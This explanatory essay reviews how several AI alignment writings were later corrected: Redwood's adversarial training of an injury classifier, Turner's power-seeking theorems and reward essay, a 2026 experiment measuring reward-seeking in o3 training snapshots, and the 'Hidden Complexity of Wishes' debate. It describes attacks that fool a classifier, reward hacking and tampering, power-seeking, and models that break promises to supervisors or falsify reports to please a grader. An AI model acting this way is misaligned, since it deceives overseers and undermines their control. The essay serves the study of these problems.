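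The project "fell well short" of its goal. Random sampling still turned up failures, adversarial training had not reduced their rate, and blatant failures remained. A team member using the rewriting tool took about 40 minutes to produce a continuation that began "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly". The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of describing an injury, low enough to pass the filter. Ziegler wrote, "We regret giving a misleading impression of how much we accomplished."

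The team also did not claim to have shown that adversarial training cannot solve this kind of problem. That would have required doing the training well, and Ziegler listed several ways in which they had not. They had told contractors to get the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so the contractors wrote ambiguous injuries, and the classifier got little practice on blatant ones. The team had also updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool, so contractors could keep repeating a trick that worked.

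The classifier was also too small to learn much from the examples. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, it would have passed more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites that the team had held back for checking, about two thirds of which were injurious. (The filter's actual threshold was far stricter, so it did catch some of these.)

Ziegler suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognize the style of adversarial examples. This would explain both the doubling on the kinds of attack it had trained on and the lack of any sign of improvement on ordinary text. He did not test the idea, but if he was right, even the modest gain in the table overstates how much more robust the classifier became.

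He also thought the task was a poor analogy. The classifier could let an injury through just because it did not understand the sentence, whereas the disasters that worried the team, such as an AI system hacking its own data centre and feeding the operators fake data, would take great skill. A larger model would make fewer mistakes on the injury task, but people would learn little about alignment from that. One commenter found that GPT-3 identified the injury in the exploding-eyes example when told to go through the text step by step. The reply was that the team had designed the example to fool a different model, so the proper test would be to attack GPT-3 with the same tool.

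### The note and its copies

The team put a status note above the first paragraph of the original post, describing the tone as "overly positive considering our somewhat weak results" and linking to *Takeaways*, which gives a full explanation. But the note does not identify the sentences that overstated the result, and the one about deceptive alignment remains unchanged in the paragraph directly below it.

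A second note appears further down, in a section on conceptual questions that the project had raised. It is a partial non-endorsement note, in which the team writes that it "no longer completely stand[s] by" the section's claims. The section mainly claims that filtering a generator is nearly as good as retraining it, that adversaries should be free to write any continuation, and that training a model to write adversarial examples is too unpromising to try. Readers have to guess which of these the team now doubts. The final version of the paper reports that the team did try training such a model, but its examples lacked variety, and many were harmless snippets that one classifier had wrongly flagged.

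Because the first note is part of the post's text, it is copied along with the post. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, offers an audio version of *High-Stakes Alignment via Adversarial Training*. The text of that version opens with the note, so listeners should hear the warning first. The course audio also includes *Takeaways From Our Robust Injury Classifier Project*. TYPE III AUDIO, which produced the narration, shows the note in its listing of course readings.

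The follow-up also got plenty of attention on the Alignment Forum. On the forum's *Adversarial Training* topic page, *Takeaways* was listed first with a score of 57, just above the original post, which had 65.

The paper has no such note. Its final version, from November 2022, describes the work as exploratory and discusses the weaknesses of the attacks. An appendix includes another blatant failure, in which a character's heart explodes. Since Ziegler's regret was about the tone of the blog post, the paper arguably needs no warning. But its abstract leaves out the team's goal of zero failures, so readers learn less from it than from the first line of the blog post.

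One number in the published record is also out of date. The abstract by Ziegler and colleagues on the conference's website still says that adversarial training tripled the time needed to find failures without tools, and an online index of machine learning papers has copied that abstract. The final version of the paper gives a factor of 2.2, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 3.5. The discrepancy is minor, since the interval includes three, but neither page has a note about it.

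### The critique and the replies

In early 2023 a group of critics posted a long assessment of Redwood on the EA Forum. In a passage quoted by a commenter, Dan H, they called the project's failure "wholly unsurprising". Hundreds or even thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to defend models against adversarial examples, with little success. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, the best-defended model still misclassified more than half the images after an attacker made barely visible changes. Redwood had let its attackers write anything, which the critics considered even harder to defend against. They thought a better literature review and conversations with specialists could have saved considerable time and money.

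Dan H thought image classifiers were the wrong comparison and suggested looking at earlier work in which people search for text that a model gets wrong. Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, agreed, and said a model from one such project, Meta's Dynabench, had seemed substantially less robust than Redwood's classifier. This was his impression of a single model, but the comparison is fairer. The photograph results concern tiny changes to any image, while Redwood needed to catch one kind of content and could tolerate rejecting a third of everything.

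A machine learning professor who had advised Redwood defended the choice of problem. He argued that almost any ambitious project that fails can look doomed in hindsight, and said people had told him not to attempt some of his own most successful work. But he faulted Redwood for taking on two difficulties at once, an unrestricted attacker and a kind of failure that only people can judge, when it mainly cared about the first. He also thought Redwood had been slow to see that its methods weren't working, partly because it didn't know the literature. The critics replied that they didn't object to the choice of problem either, and revised their text to make this clear.

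By then both sides agreed that the project had fallen short, and the critics had quoted the admission of failure in *Takeaways* as evidence. The admission also moved the discussion on to why the project had failed, which was more useful than arguing over whether it had.

*Takeaways* announced a switch to simpler tasks that a program could check, and still called adversarial training one of the most promising ways to prevent rare catastrophes. According to the professor, Redwood worked on such tasks for several months, made less progress than it wanted and stopped. This weakens the hope in *Takeaways* that an easier task and better execution might be enough. *Takeaways* has no note about this, so the warning on the first post links to a page that is also out of date.

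### Adversarial training since then

Researchers still propose adversarial training to make AI systems safer. *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, a presentation on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, suggests spending far more computing power on it. Developers would first use it to produce robust models, then use those models to keep AI agents aligned throughout reinforcement learning, instead of leaving alignment to a small final step. Redwood itself has other priorities. In November 2026 the newest posts on its blog were about limiting the computing power that companies use to improve AI, and about Google DeepMind's safety reports for its Gemini 4 models.

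## Theorems their author later called irrelevant: Alex Turner on power-seeking

In 2019 Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at Oregon State University, published a LessWrong post about his theorems on when an ideal agent seeks power. In May 2023 he added a note at the top calling the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He still thinks the theorems are true, so unlike janus he was not correcting a factual error, but he no longer thinks they describe the agents that reinforcement learning produces. In the note he refers readers to an essay he wrote in 2022. Other researchers have disputed that essay, and an experiment from 2026 gives some evidence against it.

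### The theorems

In 2008 Steve Omohundro conjectured that AI systems with very different goals would all seek power, because power helps with nearly any goal. Turner's post, now titled *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, illustrates this with three arbitrary goals: making paperclips, turning a webcam's pixels blue, and making people look happy. A system could better achieve any of these goals by avoiding shutdown, acquiring computing power and preventing anyone from changing its goal. This idea is usually called *instrumental convergence*, and several well-known AI researchers argued about it in public in 2019. One of them, Tony Zador, thought that killing all humans would be the best strategy in almost no scenarios. Turner wanted to define power and prove that instrumental convergence occurs.

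He used *Markov decision processes* (the MDPs of the title), a standard model in reinforcement learning. The agent sees the whole state of its environment, and the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. In his model, the reward *R* depends only on the state, and a reward *k* steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an agent following an optimal policy collects the most discounted reward. *V*\*(*s*, γ) is the discounted reward that agent collects from state *s* onwards.

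Turner defined the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals, and wrote it in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word. In symbols, POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ) · E[*V*\*(*s*′, γ)], where *s*′ is the state the agent's best first move leads to and E is the average over randomly drawn reward functions. In the simplest case, each state gets an independent reward between 0 and 1. The factor 1 − γ turns the total into an average per step.

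In his main example, the agent can take some candy now or wait. If it takes the candy, it stays in that state forever. If it waits, it can then choose chocolate or a hug, and it stays with that choice forever. The best of *n* random rewards between 0 and 1 averages *n*/(*n* + 1). So for an agent that cares mostly about the distant future, the candy state has a POWER of 1/2, because only one end state is possible. The waiting state has a POWER of 2/3, because two are possible, so waiting is the POWER-seeking move.

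Waiting is also optimal for two thirds of reward functions if the agent is far-sighted, because the three end states are equally likely to have the highest reward and two of them can be reached only by waiting. An agent that cares only about the next step compares the reward for candy with the reward for the waiting state itself, so waiting is optimal for half of reward functions.

For discount rates in between, let *c* be the reward for candy, *w* the reward for waiting, and *m* the better of the other two rewards. Waiting is optimal when (1 − γ)*w* + γ*m* is greater than *c*. Since *c* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability of this is the average value of the left-hand side, which is (1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3, or 1/2 + γ/6, so waiting becomes steadily more likely to be optimal as the agent becomes more patient.

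In bigger environments the majority can be much larger. In a Tic-Tac-Toe position from the post, one move keeps the game going, with five possible endings still to come, and every other move ends it at once. Continuing is optimal for 50% of reward functions, and each alternative for 10%. Turner treated shutdown as one more ending, so if an agent can reach *n* endings including shutdown, shutdown is optimal for only one reward function in *n*. The same goes for Pac-Man, where touching a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen and staying alive leads to thousands of other possibilities.

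Independent random rewards are unrealistic, because people reward some states and not others for a reason. Later versions of the accompanying paper, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), replaced this assumption with a symmetry argument. The argument starts with any reward function and covers every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. Suppose the three end states have rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to assign them, and only two put 0.9 on the candy, so a far-sighted agent should wait in the other four. More generally, if one option contains a copy of everything another offers, the first is at least as good as the second under at least half of the shuffled reward functions.

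"Most reward functions" refers to this count, which doesn't weight reward functions by how likely people are to write them. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* concedes that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The theorems suggest, for example, that optimal agents tend not to break a vase immediately, because breaking it removes options. The floor-cleaning agent described earlier is an exception.

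### From "provably" to "often"

The post's first title was "Seeking Power is Provably Instrumentally Convergent in MDPs". Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy soon noticed that Turner had misinterpreted one of the theorems, and Turner (username TurnTrout) explained the problem on 20 December 2019. As far as anyone knew, the proofs were correct, but they did not show what he had hoped, that agents head for the most powerful states.

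The follow-up by TurnTrout (2019), *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, gives a counterexample about careers. Someone can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third. People who have been to trade school can still go to college afterwards, so trade school keeps all three careers open. For a far-sighted person, trade school has a POWER of 3/4 and college has 2/3. But if each career is equally likely to be the best, two thirds of people should go straight to college, even though trade school has more POWER. An appendix to the paper has a formal version with the same numbers.

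The problem was a theorem about sets of paths through the environment. In Shah's summary, if one set contributes 2*K* times as much POWER as another, it is at least *K* times as likely to be optimal. But a path's contribution to POWER already depends on how often that path is optimal, so nobody could use the theorem to predict where agents would go without already knowing. TurnTrout called the relationship "a bit tautological" and softened the post's language.

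About a year later, Turner fully rewrote the post for LessWrong's annual review of posts from 2019, having spent several hundred hours extending the results in the meantime. In the new version, he asks whether seeking POWER must be optimal for most goals and answers "Nope." He adds a more extreme counterexample, in which an agent chooses between a dead end and a state with one more choice. If high rewards are more common than low ones, the dead end is optimal for about 91% of reward functions at a suitable discount rate. The theorems in the rewritten post therefore come with conditions, mainly that the agent cares a lot about the future and that one option leads to strictly more endings.

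Turner also changed the title, replacing "convergent" with "robustly instrumental" after Andrew Critch, who later became a coauthor of the paper, asked what exactly was converging. The current title uses "convergently" again, but Turner's comment announcing and defending the first change is still under the post. In July 2021 he added an author's note in the middle of the text, saying that the theorems no longer needed independent rewards and that the post described the sixth version of the paper.

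In the annual review, the researcher John Wentworth wrote a long critique of the post. He thought the definition of power was basically right but the setting was wrong. A state in a Markov decision process has no parts, which makes it hard to represent resources, several agents competing for them, or an action that changes only a small part of the world. He pointed out that the long run of a strategy game depends mainly on a few resource counts, and that a good theory would explain why. Turner agreed and was delighted with the review. They discussed how to describe the environment, but neither questioned the assumption that turned out to be the problem, which was that a trained agent would want what its reward function scores.

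### The reason for the 2023 note

In the May 2023 note, Turner calls the post's picture of reward functions "cripplingly unrealistic". He expects the post to harm readers' intuitions unless they have already absorbed his 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target". He recommends that essay to anyone who reads only one of his alignment posts.

The essay argues that textbooks mislead readers about the trained system when they describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximize a numerical reward signal. In the simplest policy-gradient method, each update changes the network's parameters θ in proportion to *R* · ∇ log π(*a*|*s*), where π(*a*|*s*) is the probability the network gave to the action *a* it took. The reward *R* scales the change, so a high reward makes the same action more likely next time by strengthening whatever computations produced it. The network doesn't need to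 observe the reward, and nothing in the formula gives it a desire for high reward. Turner suggested replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater" to avoid the word's pleasant associations.

Suppose developers reward an agent for eating pizza. It may come to want pizza or reward, or it may just acquire a habit. Turner calls it a reward optimizer only if it reliably prefers the reward to the pizza when it can get only one.

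This undercuts the use of the theorems in arguments about AI risk. They count reward functions and assume an agent that behaves optimally for each one. If training on a reward function does not make a system want to maximize it, we can't tell from a count of reward functions how many trained systems would seek power. Trained systems might still seek power, since even an agent that wants pizza will get more of it if nobody switches it off. But that argument depends on which goals training produces and how well the agent plans, which the theorems don't cover.

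Another researcher had made this objection while Turner was still developing the theory. The critic wrote that the goals an agent might learn are very different from the space of reward functions. The critic also thought that optimal behaviour was the wrong thing to study, because the optimal policy for anything like the real world is impossibly complex. One can know almost nothing about optimal play in StarCraft and still be sure that a program trained to play it won't take over the world.

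Turner answered that physicists start with a spherical cow and add the details later. He also argued that optimality tells us what a superintelligence *won't* do, just as he could be confident that Garry Kasparov would not let him win in two moves. The critic replied that some simple models leave people understanding less than before. Turner later added a note to one of his comments in that thread, conceding that the critic had been very right and that not listening was a serious error.

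In 2024 Turner extended his criticism to other arguments for catastrophic risk from AI, including ones that assume a trained system will want reward. The philosopher David Thorstad has independently argued that power-seeking theorems do not show that AI systems are likely to disempower humanity. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* had already left open whether or when agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others, and said that its results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. But it also said that its key conclusions should generalize beyond optimal agents, and Turner questions this step in his essay.

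### What readers of the post and the paper see

The note on the post is hard to miss because it comes before the first sentence. It is dated and links to something better. Its main fault is that it came late. Turner had published the essay in 2022, but readers of the post got no warning until the following May. The body of the post still ends with his suspicion that power-seeking is the reason capable, goal-directed agents are dangerous by default. His comment from the annual review, further down, still describes him as "excited" about the post. A reader who has seen the note can work out that these passages are older, but can't tell from it which of them he has given up.

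In the note, Turner does not dismiss all his work on power-seeking. He links to a later paper he wrote with Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which he describes as more realistic about reward functions. That paper covers decision-makers ranging from optimal to random, including ones that learn from their environment. According to its abstract, the real world is not fully observable, and trained agents need not be even approximately optimal for their reward.

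The original theorems also appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The conference's page for Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, has only the title, authors and abstract, with no notice. The abstract still states that, in many environments where someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to seek power. This is mathematically true, so it needs no correction. But a researcher who finds the work through the conference, and perhaps trusts it more for that reason, won't learn that its first author thinks the approach gives a false picture of training.

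### The audit of 2025

By 2025, language models often cheated on programming tasks, for example by hardcoding the answers that the tests expected. People call this *reward hacking*, and some asked Turner whether it refuted his essay. He began drafting a post conceding that the essay had been partly wrong, but then decided that it hadn't been and published a claim-by-claim audit of it.

| Claim in the 2022 essay | Turner's verdict in 2025 |
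|---|---|
| Reward is not, by definition, what a trained system tries to maximize | Stands |
| In realistic settings, reward functions do not represent goals | Stands |
| Systems trained by reinforcement learning will not primarily try to maximize the reward signal | The evidence so far supports it, but he is less confident than in 2022 |

He defends the third claim by separating two meanings of reward hacking. In *specification gaming*, the system finds an unintended way to complete the task, such as hardcoding the answers. In *reward optimization*, it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the program that computes the reward. Turner thinks that nearly everything people have observed is specification gaming, which the essay was not about. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic nudged a Claude model step by step towards modifying its own reward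 function, and the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

This is good evidence that the model had little tendency to tamper, but tampering is only one form of reward optimization. A system could also choose ordinary actions because it expected them to be rewarded, and Turner acknowledged that nobody had a reliable test for this. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may only be using "reward" as shorthand for doing well, or repeating text about AI from its training data.

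Turner also withdrew an argument from a 2022 essay. He had reasoned that a system early in training does not know what reward is, so training cannot strengthen a desire for it, much as people come to love their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. But language models have read about reinforcement learning before it starts, so they may already have thoughts about getting reward that training could strengthen. Turner admitted that he had not understood language models well enough at the time, although the essay did mention that he hadn't analysed what pretraining would change. This part of the essay is a good example of a pre-language-model framing, and Turner has now labelled it as one.

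The audit ends up more informative than any of the notes on the older posts. Redwood's readers had to guess which claims in a section the team had stopped believing, while Turner's readers get a verdict on each. He also made a prediction that could prove him wrong. He does not expect anyone to show that ordinary reinforcement learning has produced a system that does all of the following:

- It picks reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward, in more than 70% of clear choices and across varied tasks.
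- It acquired this behaviour without instructions or demonstrations that told it to maximize reward.
- It tries to influence the reward signal itself and not merely to find an unintended solution.

But in this format Turner judges his own work, and he chose how to word the claims. The original essay set out two main claims, while Turner listed three. Because the third includes the word "primarily", a lot of possible evidence wouldn't count against it. A system could care a great deal about reward and still care more about something else.

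The line between reward tampering and specification gaming is also blurry. One commenter mentioned a model that was told to make a program run faster and overwrote the timer to show zero. This is tampering if the timer is part of the reward function, but another commenter preferred to treat the timer as an input to that function, like a camera, which makes it specification gaming. Someone else suggested that OpenAI's o3 model wanted to "solve the task" in a sense closer to reward than to what people intended. On this view, models that aren't pure reward optimizers may still become dangerous in much the same way.

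### A withdrawn review and a simple counterexample

One reviewer in the annual review ranked the essay among the best posts of its year. The reviewer had assumed that agents optimize reward more or less by definition, and credited the essay with clearing this up. The reviewer later retracted the praise, but when someone asked why, called the retraction an overreaction that came from being unsure about the details of the algorithms and deferring to people who disagreed with Turner.

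The reviewer then reinstated the review with a clarification. Readers might have taken the review to mean that reward-seeking is unlikely, but the reviewer considered some forms of it very likely and gave a Claude model's hacking of unit tests as a real example. Turner would call the same behaviour specification gaming. The two agree on the essay's main point but use different terms for the most important evidence.

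A more technical critic argued that the essay is wrong even about the algorithms it was meant for. Turner had said in a comment that it applied to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly without modeling its environment. The critic replied that such a method can train a network that does its own learning, and gave the example of a choice between a left and a right lever, where only the left one gives a reward.

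A simple network with no inputs, trained while the left lever gives the reward, learns to pull left. If the levers are then swapped, it keeps pulling left, because that is all it has learned. Turner's description fits this network. A second network has a memory and sees the rewards it has received so far, and the levers are swapped from time to time during its training. After a swap, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times, gets no reward, and switches to the other one, without any change to its parameters. The training algorithm does not represent an environment, but it has produced a network that tracks which lever gives the reward and seeks that reward.

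This refutes the idea that model-free training cannot produce a reward-seeker, but it doesn't show how often that happens. The network with a memory received its rewards as an input and had to use them to do well. A language model in training may not see its score, although it may see test results and may guess what the grader is looking for. We need experiments to find out whether it learns to act on such guesses.

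### Measuring what the model thinks the grader wants

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment, run jointly by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. During training, an automated process called the *grader* scores a model's output. A model whose goal is a high score from the grader and a model whose goal is to do what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the team changed what the model believed about the grader and checked whether its behaviour changed too.

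They did not simply put the new belief in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognize a test. Instead they fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, in which the belief is true. In one set, for example, the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python). If the model then writes more comprehensions, though, it may only have concluded that users like them as well. The documents therefore also describe a second authority with the opposite preference, and the team trained a second copy of the model on documents with the two preferences swapped. The *gap* is

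*R*(grader wants *f*, other wants not-*f*) − *R*(grader wants not-*f*, other wants *f*),

where *f* is a feature such as comprehensions and *R* is how often it appears in the model's code. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. For averages over several features, the team converted each rate *R* to log-odds, log(*R*/(1 − *R*)), so that rates close to 0 or 100% would not hide a change.

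To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, one to please users, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. For the version trained to please the grader, the gap between the grader and users was 81 percentage points. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users appeared to slightly favour the grader. The researchers blame that version's training, partly because the unmodified model already leaned towards the grader. This is plausible, but the method still failed one of their checks.

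They then tested four snapshots from the reinforcement learning run behind OpenAI's o3, all without safety training. Each snapshot required 36 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of three coding features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader rose from the early snapshots to the late ones, whether the grader was paired with users, leadership or a fictional EU law. For pairs without the grader, the gap changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

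The most striking result comes from a test of honesty in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then finds that it cannot finish its coding task without the tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Snapshot | Broke its promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
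|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% needs careful interpretation because the late snapshot broke its promise about as often before anyone fine-tuned it on the documents. Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task did not make it less honest, but believing that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise nearly every time. This isn't reassuring, because it suggests that the model's honesty depended on expecting a reward. The results followed the same pattern in a second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

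Redwood Research supplied two models it had trained to reward-hack. On comprehensions, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points for the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b, against 33 for the unmodified model. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had adopted hacking less fully. Turner's distinction between specification gaming and caring about reward is real, but training a model to game specifications seems to push it towards caring about reward.

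The team found that the results were not explained by later snapshots absorbing the documents better, or by their reasoning for longer and so recalling the documents more often. It could not rule out that something in the documents favoured one authority. The results apply only to the kinds of task tested, and to snapshots that never had the safety training OpenAI gives its released models.

Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. Suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

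None of this contradicts the first two claims in Turner's audit. Højmark and colleagues themselves cite his essay for the point that a model can earn high reward without having any concept of reward. The third claim is harder to judge because it covers only models that value the grader's approval for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues' definition also includes models that use that approval to protect some other goal, such as avoiding modification, according to their summary on OpenAI's blog, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026).

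The results do not meet his conditions for being wrong either. The model that broke its promise did so to complete the task, and it did not try to alter the reward. In one transcript that comes closer, a user asks for a random odd number, stray metadata describes a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4. The team picked this example by hand, so it shows that the behaviour exists but not how common it is.

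The experiment has, however, made another part of the audit out of date. In 2025 Turner reasonably wrote that nobody knew how to test reliably why a system chose an action. Comparing copies of a model with opposite beliefs is an imperfect test, but it is the kind he asked for. On the o3 snapshots, it found that pleasing the grader mattered more as training went on.

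## An old argument whose meaning is disputed: "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes"

Unlike Turner, who used his note to warn readers off an old post, Eliezer Yudkowsky added a note in May 2024 to defend his 2007 essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", which describes a magical rescue that goes wrong. Some readers had taken the essay as a warning that machines would not understand what we mean. When language models clearly did understand, these readers concluded that he had been wrong. Yudkowsky replied that they had misread the essay. People who know it well disagree about what it claims, so it is hard to decide whether any of its claims are outdated.

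### The rescue

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The user can also set a reset probability for each outcome. If an outcome would normally happen with probability *p* and the device resets it with probability *r*, the chance that the user ends up with it is proportional to *p*(1 − *r*). If a fair coin has a reset probability of 99% for heads and 1% for tails, the odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails. To get as much of something as possible, the user can make *r* fall as the amount rises, without needing to know the maximum.

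In the story, your elderly mother is inside a burning building, and you use a wheelchair and can't go in after her. The Pump does not take instructions in English, so you give it a photo of her and make the reset probability fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the sky, rapidly increasing her distance from the centre.

The Pump also has an Emergency Regret Button. Any future in which you press it has a reset probability of almost 1, which is supposed to rule out results that would upset you. But the button doesn't rule out futures in which you die before reaching it, and a burning beam falls and kills you first.

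If you forbid explosions, your mother falls out of a window and breaks her neck instead. Each patch excludes only the disasters you have thought of, so a complete wish would have to include your judgement of every possible future. These judgements depend on far more than distance. Yudkowsky asks whether it would be all right to save her at the cost of the family dog, a convicted murderer, or every copy of a Bach fugue. He concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

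Yudkowsky states the point in terms of *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A very short program can produce a million sevens in a row, but a program that produces a million random digits generally has to be about as long as the digits. He grants that a person's judgements must have a finite description, because the brain is finite, but he thinks the description is long. He supports this with examples and does not estimate the length.

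### Three claims readers have found in it

- *Complexity*: any full description of what people value is long.
- *Understanding*: a machine could not work out what people value.
- *Motivation*: it is hard to make a machine act on what people value, even if it understands.

Whether a set of rules is complex, whether someone understands it, and whether they want to follow it are separate questions. For example, an accountant may understand every line of a complex tax code and still not want to pay tax.

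Yudkowsky makes the complexity claim explicitly. Near the end, he also makes a version of the motivation claim, writing that to be safe "a genie must share the same values that led you to make the wish". The understanding claim is much harder to find. The Pump is not a mind, and its user never explains anything to it, so it cannot misunderstand.

### What Barnett thought GPT-4 had changed

The best-known argument that language models have undercut this line of thought is Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). It concerns *value specification*, which Barnett also called value identification. This means writing into a computer an explicit function that rates outcomes roughly as ordinary people would. The argument is therefore not exactly about any of the three claims above.

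A solution to the specification problem is a function that designers can consult. This differs from a machine that understands our values, because such a machine might lie about them or keep quiet. Barnett argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 was well on its way to being such a function. It answered moral questions sensibly and generally did what people meant, even when that differed from what they had literally said. He expected developers would soon be able to ask a successor whether an outcome was good and get answers about as reliable as an average person's.

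Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that anyone knew how to make a powerful system maximize a function that reflected them. But he thought MIRI, Yudkowsky's organisation, had once considered it hard both to specify such a function and to make a system maximize it, and that its staff should become somewhat more optimistic now that specifying one looked easier.

His point can be stated in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. Let *V* be human values and *M* a trained language model. *K*(*V*), the length of the shortest program for *V*, may be enormous. But *K*(*V* | *M*), the length of the shortest program for *V* that can use *M*, may be tiny, because the program only has to query *M* about what is good. Barnett called a commenter's summary of the argument in roughly these terms reasonably accurate.

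His evidence for MIRI's earlier views was what its staff had written and said. Nate Soares, for example, wrote in a 2016 paper that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a talk the next year, he used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called the scene pretty realistic for a fictional depiction of AI. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cares about.

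Barnett guessed that MIRI had expected machines to master language only shortly before they became dangerously capable, too late for the skill to help with alignment. He had some evidence, since Yudkowsky answered "Well said" to someone who wrote in 2010 that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English".

### MIRI's replies

Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger replied in the comments. Yudkowsky wrote that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a human will give a thumbs-up. Complexity mattered to him because nobody has a reliable way to get anything into an AI's preferences, and the more complicated the thing is, the harder and more dangerous the attempt becomes. In his view, an AI's ability to predict our values helps with this about as much as smooth ball bearings help with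 building a perpetual motion machine.

Soares came closer to what Barnett had argued. He thought the hard part of specification was finding concepts that remain good when a very powerful system pursues them as far as it can, rather than knowing to call for help when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre.

Suppose a judge rates a million plans and gives top marks to the 100 excellent ones and, by mistake, to 100 terrible ones. Someone sampling plans at random would rarely come across an error, because only one plan in 10,000 is misjudged. But a system that searches for top marks will find 200 plans, half of them terrible. Redwood's injury classifier had this weakness. It rarely failed on ordinary text, but people who went looking for a failure could find one.

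The same disagreement had already come up over faces. Katja Grace, who had written a long list of gaps in the case for AI risk, pointed out that machine learning systems learn what faces look like without leaving out the nose. Soares was not persuaded and wanted to see whether the image a model rated *most* face-like would look human. Others objected that image generators do not work by maximizing a face score, so nobody needs that image. A model that rates outcomes but has rare blind spots is dangerous if future AI systems search for the highest-rated outcome, but it may be good enough if they mostly produce typical examples of good behaviour.

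Bensinger went through Barnett's quotations one at a time. He read the broom story as showing that, even for a small task, it is hard to write a goal that a system can maximize without doing damage, however well the system understands English. He also asked what anyone gains by consulting an AI about values when an AI system could already consult a person. Another commenter extended this point, arguing that a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers what is good is also very short, yet nobody thinks it solves part of the alignment problem.

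The phone call is a good answer to the idea that a short program is valuable in itself. It is a weaker answer to Barnett's practical point, because developers can ask a model millions of questions during training, which they can't do with a stranger on the phone. Bensinger still wanted to know how developers would use the answers to control a system's goals.

Bensinger and Soares both made concessions that help explain the dispute. Bensinger thought that MIRI's use of the term "value specification" had probably been needlessly confusing. He also found some points in his 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care" false or confusingly written, and acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to reach GPT-4's level of language ability so early. Soares said that when he introduced people to the problem, he had generally started with the fragility of human values because most of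 them noticed that difficulty first. His best guess was that developers should point the machine at people and have it work out what they want, rather than describe goodness directly. He put the choice of what to optimize at less than a fifth of the whole problem, though a reader who knew only the introductory material could easily think it was most of it.

### Barnett's complaint

Barnett objected that the replies refuted a claim he had never made. His post says more than once that MIRI did not expect AI to fail to understand human values. He later added a note at the top asking readers not to come away believing that MIRI had expected this.

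This is a fair description of how Yudkowsky's reply begins. But the replies also answer Barnett's real argument. Their answer is that a function good enough for everyday moral questions may fail under heavy optimization, and that nobody knows how to make an AI want what the function recommends. Barnett could reasonably say that this was beside his historical point, because he was asking whether people at MIRI used to think specification was hard, and the replies mostly explained why alignment is still hard.

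A year later, Barnett still stood by the content but thought he had worded it too carelessly. He restated his main idea without reference to what MIRI had believed. He wrote that around 2015, people on LessWrong commonly expected designers to give an AI a subtly wrong goal, which the AI would then follow rigidly to a disastrous extreme. Language models do not usually treat instructions this way. This version is much easier to test than the original because it only requires looking at how models behave.

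### The note of May 2024

In a May 2024 note above the essay, Yudkowsky writes that people are misrepresenting the essay as proof that he or MIRI once expected superintelligences to have great difficulty understanding or predicting human values. He calls this obviously false and says the example "is not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all!" He says the essay is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, which matters within a larger argument because it affects how much one has to get an AI to *want*.

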